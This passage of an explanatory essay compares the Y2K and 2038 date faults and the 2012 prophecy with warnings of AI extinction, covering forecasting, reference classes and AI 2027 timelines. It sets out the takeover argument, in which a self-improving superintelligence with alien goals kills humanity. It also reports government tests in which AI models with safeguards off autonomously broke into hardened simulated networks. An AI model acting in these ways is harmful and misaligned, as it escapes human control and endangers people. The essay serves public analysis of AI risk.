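Linux, which runs many servers and appliances, has been able to keep 32-bit machines working past the date since 2020, but the programs that run on it also need rebuilding. Debian, one of its main distributions, rebuilt its programs for the version it released in August 2025, except in the edition for old Intel PCs, which people keep mainly to run old programs that the change would break. File formats and databases need separate repairs. In 2025 the timestamp type in MySQL, a widely used database, still stopped at the last second of the 32-bit count.

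In 2026 the systems still exposed to the 2038 problem are mostly equipment that nobody updates, such as industrial controllers, and there is no reliable count of them. As with Y2K, owners can test for the fault by setting a clock forward, but an attacker can trigger it the same way. In September 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that one make of fuel-tank gauge could not handle times beyond a certain point. Anyone able to change the gauge's clock could cause login errors and put it out of service before 2038.

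Few people outside computing have heard of the 2038 fault, perhaps because the date is not a round number and no one has linked it to scripture. But it is also early. Peter de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" six years and four months before the 2000 rollover, and the same point for the 2038 fault comes in September 2031.

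## What the two episodes say about warnings of AI catastrophe

The 2038 fault has an exact date and a known repair, and hardly anyone worries about it. A warning with neither reached far more people in 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and posted that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which the magazine calls nearly identical, drew 6.1 million. Since the argument had hardly changed, the larger audience is little evidence that the danger had grown.

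Commentators soon brought up Y2K in discussing warnings of AI catastrophe. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, Strom (2026) links to another of his articles, whose headline describes AI doom as Y2K, climate change and Covid "rolled up into one package". The Maya date appears less often, mostly in lists of doomsdays that did not happen. People who fear AI also cite Y2K, as a disaster that programmers prevented.

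### Dooms that never came

The simplest sceptical argument is that everyone who predicted the end of the world was wrong, so the people predicting it now are wrong too. The essayist deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, adds that earlier prophets also thought they were the exception because they were smarter than their predecessors. James Lewis, in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and lists the population bomb, peak oil and others. Thelot, in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, concludes that the AI apocalypse resembles earlier prophecies and should concern policymakers less.

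Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a more careful history and finds no popular fear before the First World War that technology would end civilisation. In the 1930s people feared bombing, and after 1945 they feared nuclear fallout, then overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter and a planet too hot to live on. The article concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. The list is evidence of how readily people believe such predictions. If people are always ready to believe in some technological apocalypse, widespread alarm about AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but that readiness is not evidence that AI is safe.

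Scott Alexander attacked the cruder argument in a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He called it the "coffeepocalypse" argument, after someone's claim that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. One false alarm shows only that alarms can be false, which everyone already knew. People also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To show that such warnings are usually false, somebody would have to show that false alarms outnumber the dangers people ignored. Alexander thinks nobody has made that count and perhaps nobody could.

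Alexander is not neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI may destroy humanity. But he found the same mistake on his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had enjoyed the story, then realised that we can learn no more about superintelligent AI from it than from coffee. He adds that it matters how somebody found an example, because we learn almost nothing from a false alarm if they went looking for one.

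A long list of failed warnings is better than a single example, but only if the warnings on it really failed. Lewis includes a 2019 warning of a pandemic that would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths, and counts it as wrong because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years. But that is only the number of reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. The pandemic also began within about a year of the warning, so a hospital that had stocked up on masks in response would have benefited.

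Palladium counts pollution as a failed apocalypse, yet it also reports that wealthy countries spent the 1970s requiring factories to install scrubbers and treat their waste. Y2K presents the same difficulty, because people acted before the disaster was due. Stanley Baldwin's 1932 speech is also hard to classify. He said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. War came seven years later, bombers destroyed large parts of many cities, and about 7 per cent of Europe's people died, by Palladium's estimate. Baldwin was right about the bombing but wrong about the end of civilisation, so his warning doesn't fit a list of successes and failures. The speech also appears to be the source of a quotation in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026), the political scientist John Mueller's reply to the claim that AI has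 a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade.

Every dated prophecy on record that gave no cause for the disaster has failed, and the 2012 prophecy was one of them. To put warnings about AI in the same group, a sceptic has to examine them and show that they are equally empty.

### The warning that people heeded

A specialist in software maintenance uses Y2K in the opposite way in a forum post, *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, written after watching Martyn Thomas's lecture on the date fault. ("Alignment" is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.) The writer thinks governments handled Covid badly and hopes that preventing an AI disaster will be more like Y2K. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, also says that people met the Y2K challenge successfully, but adds that the episode cannot show whether AI will end the world.

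This argument requires Y2K to have been a disaster in the making, which was true of some systems, such as those in banks, but not of others, such as lifts. It also assumes that a method that worked on dates would work on AI, and the forum post itself gives reasons to doubt this. Y2K had a definite end, anyone could see what would happen to an unrepaired system by changing its clock, and the fault did not adapt. According to the post, a bank could send its consultants home without a "Y2K-Delta" variant bringing the problem back. A reader added that each system needed only one repair, which its owner could schedule at any time over about three years. AI companies, by contrast, keep releasing new models, and a check on one model does not show that its successor is safe.

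Anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can also claim that people prevented it by heeding the warning. The clock tests support that claim for some Y2K systems. Nobody yet has similar evidence for AI extinction, so it would be premature to credit the warnings with our survival so far.

Noonan, in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, a newspaper column from about 2023, agrees with the sceptics that the expected havoc did not arrive in 2000, but she thinks computers have been causing it slowly ever since, and she fears AI. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the date fault was real but suspects that the AI scare is largely commercial, a repeat of the spending frenzy around Y2K. The comparison fits loosely enough to support either view of AI, and both writers probably formed theirs before making it.

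### The search for a reference class

To estimate a probability, forecasters usually start from a reference class, the set of past cases most like the new one. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no such set exists for human extinction caused by AI. They accept that how well a reference class fits is a matter of degree. An accident forecast might vary by 20 per cent with the choice of data, and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has found useful comparisons even for Greece leaving the euro, which no country had done. People have compared AI with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and large accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent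 system or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes supply a probability when there are no past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can extend the curve to large ones. There is no such curve for AI, which leaves personal judgement, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, at least 100 times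 the estimates from the lowest quarter of superforecasters.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, had already used reference classes to estimate the probability of extinction, which Narayanan and Kapoor think cannot work. Different classes, and different ways of combining them, gave starting probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He took this as a case for concern that did not depend on speculation, though most of the classes did not make extinction more likely than not. Sceptics can also cite these estimates, because the highest is about 1,700 times the lowest.

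How much this matters depends on the decision. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths, which is enough to justify a lot of safety research. If AI could save more lives than that, the same chance would be a poor reason to stop AI development altogether, but a 1 in 6 chance would be an excellent reason to stop.

Even a long record of failed doomsday predictions does not imply that the next one has no chance of coming true. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If all of 100 predictions have failed, the chance that the next one comes true is 1 ÷ 102, or about 1 per cent. The rule assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones, which is the point in dispute. The class "dated ends of the world" includes 2012 but fits AI badly, since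 most AI warnings give no date. The class "engineers warning about their own systems" includes Y2K and leaves out 2012. Choosing between these classes still requires asking how the danger is supposed to arise.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions would not show whose extinction forecast to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Forecasting contests often score people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under that rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the accurate forecaster was 95 per cent likely to have the better score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

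The figure of a hundred million depends on the setup of the comparison. The two forecasters predict different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, so only one event in a hundred is rare enough to distinguish the forecasters. If both predicted the same events, all with true probabilities below 1 per cent, about a thousand events would be enough. Insurers have that many rare events to learn from, but there have not been a thousand technologies that might have ended humanity, so the difficulty for AI is still the lack of comparable cases.

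They think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gives a 0 per cent chance to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number.

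A reader commented beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say confidently, as the essay does, that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify their estimates. This is a reasonable political principle, but it determines only who must prove the case, not how large the risk is. Drug regulators, by contrast, place the burden on the company that wants to sell the drug.

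Another reader asked how the probabilities account for human action. An asteroid's path does not depend on us, so an astronomer can estimate the risk before anyone tries to divert it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a usable product. John Koskinen's warning about Y2K explicitly described what would happen if everyone stopped work in early 1998. A 10 per cent estimate for AI might describe the risk with safety work or without it, and the two would call for different policies.

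Defenders of forecasting have also replied that a number is clearer than a word such as "possible" and puts the forecaster's reputation at stake. But a number does not always make clear how worried the forecaster is. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of doom at 15 per cent and called herself an optimist. The argument about reputation fails for extinction, because no one would be alive to credit a forecaster who was right.

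### Predictions that nobody survives to check

Any prediction of human extinction whose date has passed must have been wrong, because a correct one would have left no historians. Suppose a hundred worlds like ours each received twenty warnings of extinction, each with a 5 per cent chance of coming true. The chance that a world survives all twenty is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. Historians in the 36 or so surviving worlds would find that all twenty warnings had failed, just as they would if the warnings had been nonsense.

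Philosophers disagree about whether survivors learn anything about the risk from having survived. Some say they don't, because they could not have observed anything else. John Leslie's story of the firing squad suggests they do. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed being killed, but would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. If survival does count as evidence, someone who began by giving equal odds to a 5 per cent risk each time and no risk at all should now give the 5 per cent risk a probability of 0.36 ÷ 1.36, or about 26 per cent. If it doesn't, the odds stay even. Either way, the unbroken record of failed predictions is weaker evidence of safety than deBoer's argument requires.

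This problem applies to fewer warnings than people sometimes suggest. Nearly every Y2K forecast, including the gloomiest, would have left plenty of survivors to say whether it had come true, so its failure counts in full. Believers in Nibiru did expect the end of humanity, but nobody needs the historical record to reject a planet that should have been visible to the naked eye. The problem matters most for real dangers that did not end in disaster. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. Mueller includes this among the failed alarms, and Morgenthau was wrong that war was inevitable. But Lewis, who dismisses the AI warnings, thinks that nuclear war was a real threat to whole societies, so he cannot treat its absence as proof that there was no danger.

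Years without a catastrophe do little to test a modest estimate of its probability. Suppose one person gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 0.1 per cent, so that they put the chance of survival at 90 and 99.9 per cent. After a decade without extinction, someone who initially thought them equally credible would still give the first a 47 per cent chance of being right. The only quick way to learn more is to look at the steps that would have to come before the disaster, as astronomers do when they count small asteroids.

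### Five questions to ask of a warning

The two episodes suggest some questions that people could have asked before either date arrived and can ask about AI now.

| Question | Y2K | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a stated mechanism? | Yes for the fault; for a general collapse, only the claim that failures would spread | None in the Maya texts; modern writers supplied several that contradicted physics |
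| Does the date follow from it? | Yes, from the two-digit year | No; several writers moved their dates to fit |
| Can people test parts beforehand? | Yes, by setting a clock forward | Yes, by looking for the planet, which was not there |
| Do forecasters revise when results come in? | Many did during 1999, and Yourdon did months after the date | Some moved the date or said the planet was invisible |
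| Who gains from alarm, and who from calm? | Consultants and sellers of supplies; firms hiding their faults | Publishers and a film studio; almost nobody |

The AI warnings do have a mechanism. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), a critic of both *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces the two works to a chain of reasoning that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. The argument is that AI systems become good enough at AI research to improve their successors, so progress speeds up sharply and leads to a superintelligence, far more capable than people. Its goals differ from ours, and it kills us in pursuing them.

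That is much more than the Maya prophecy offered, but it is less exact than 00 minus 65. Disagreements about each step also grow when the steps are multiplied together. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 20 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, arrives at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Someone who gives each step 80 per cent arrives at 51 per cent. This may explain part of the spread in the tournament.

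Few warnings of AI catastrophe give a date, but *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with Alexander and others, gives several. In its scenario, AI matches the best human programmers early in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. *AI 2027* derives its dates from measured trends, so they depend on how the catastrophe is supposed to happen, whereas the date 21 December 2012 did not. But they are sensitive to the assumed rate of growth. If an ability must grow a hundredfold, that takes about 6.6 doublings, which means 40 months if it doubles every six months and 80 if it doubles every twelve.

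Other forecasters give much later dates for a related event. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. These dates put a broad form of human-level AI about twenty years later than *AI 2027* does. Someone could expect this milestone and still expect a good outcome, so the dates are not forecasts of extinction.

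In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) reports that Coxon told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Because Coxon said "might", humanity's survival to 2031 would not refute the claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). His statement is more precise than Coxon's, but a decade without catastrophe would be only weak evidence against it.

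Marcus, a cognitive scientist who rejects the five-year claim, points out that Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, because he worked there for about three years in all. But some of what Coxon says is speculation or outside his expertise. Similarly, Ed Yourdon knew a great deal about late software projects but had no special knowledge of whether New York would come to resemble Beirut.

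Some steps in the AI argument can be tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and records whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. In December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network, without human help, in every completed run. That network was hardened and had no deliberately planted weakness. Both models did original security research to get in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

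The conditions favoured the models, since the institute had switched their safeguards off, no defenders were responding, and an error in the set-up gave them extra access at the start. Still, the results are strong evidence that AI could break into networks, which is one of the things a dangerous system would need to do. They don't show that a model would do this unasked, or that it would lead to the end of humanity. An engineer who set a plant's clock forward in 1997 saw the whole failure, whereas the institute tested only one ability that might contribute to a catastrophe.

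It also matters whether test results raise or lower concern. During 1999, tests kept lowering the expected failure rate of embedded chips, and a sensible observer became calmer. In this area of AI, eight months of tests showed ability growing rapidly. Someone who had learned from Y2K that tests tend to calm scares would have predicted the opposite.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have publicly checked the forecast they made in *AI 2027*. At the end of 2025 they built a new model that put the full automation of programming some years later than their old model had. Early in 2026 they judged that progress in 2025 on the quantities they had forecast had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In April 2026 they moved their dates earlier, and Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of programming went from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.

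Human Progress, a website that stresses improvements in living standards, complains that doom forecasters never name the date after which they would admit error. It quotes Stewart Brand, who once supported the population forecaster Paul Ehrlich, asking how many years the world must fail to end before someone concludes that the reason for expecting the end was wrong. The question is fair to put to Yudkowsky, who has mostly declined to give dates, but less fair to Kokotajlo's group, which revised its forecast before the date passed, in both directions and for stated reasons. Nancy Lieder, by contrast, changed the date of Nibiru's arrival only after it had failed to appear. *AI 2027* will face a harder test if its new dates also pass.

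Several critics think the AI industry profits from the alarm. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, writes that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry says it will kill us all, because attention brings investment. Strom suspects a plan to create a cartel of companies too big to fail, protected by regulations that they helped to write. These motives are plausible, and the consultants who sold Y2K repairs had similar ones. But the consultants were right about the banks' accounts, so a financial interest is a reason to check a claim rather than reject it.

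Some people also have an interest in playing down the risks of AI. An AI company that wants customers and few regulations benefits if the public isn't worried about AI, and so do its investors. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Sarah Guo, who founded a venture capital firm, told a New York Times conference that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Victorian doctors did worry that railway travel could drive passengers mad, but that is a smaller claim than the end of the world.

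### Where the likeness fails

In *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, the blogger Bryan (2026) objects to comparing the two. Y2K had a fixed deadline, while the AI danger always seems to be five years away. Nobody wanted two-digit years to break bank software, but millions of people want AI to become more capable. People also knew how to fix the Y2K problem, though the work was tedious.

The biggest difference between the Year 2000 problem and the risk from AI is that the Year 2000 problem had a known repair. A programmer could find the line that subtracted two-digit years, change it and run the program again. Developers train an AI model on examples and then study what it does, so there is often no line of code to correct. Researchers have proposed many ways to keep a superintelligent system under control, but they do not agree that any of them would work.

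A Y2K repair also protected the firm that paid for it. If one bank fixed its software and its rival did not, the first bank's customers were still mostly safe. A company that delays a dangerous AI model gets no such protection if a competitor builds one, and it may lose business. Regulators and trade bodies persuaded reluctant firms to make Y2K repairs that were already in those firms' interest. Slowing AI development might require persuading firms or countries to act against their own interest.

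John Quiggin's policy of fixing faults once they appeared worked for office doors and small firms' invoices. It may work for many AI faults, such as a chatbot that gives wrong refunds. It cannot work for extinction, and it works badly for any failure that prevents people from making repairs. So even if Quiggin was right about the Y2K spending, his argument does not apply to the worst AI scenarios, though it is a good argument against treating every AI product as a potential catastrophe.

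These differences do not all favour the pessimists. Y2K was easier to fix than AI would be, so the lack of disaster in 2000 is little reassurance about AI. But engineers could show anyone the Y2K fault, while nobody can demonstrate a superintelligence with lethal goals before it exists. The case for alarm about AI therefore depends more on argument than the case for Y2K repairs did.

Loeb thinks the Year 2000 problem is better compared with less dramatic dangers than an AI catastrophe. Two American standards, from 1968 and 1971, let programmers exchange dates with two-digit years, and both mentioned four digits for data that crossed a century. By the 1990s, systems that ran power, banking and telephones used two-digit years, and even people who had never used a computer depended on those systems. Bob Bemer had described that dependence in 1974, when he wrote that "we are at the mercy of a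 system that must be fully operational". Companies are now adding AI to the same industries, again to save money, and Loeb asks which of today's harmless-looking technical standards will cause trouble in thirty years.
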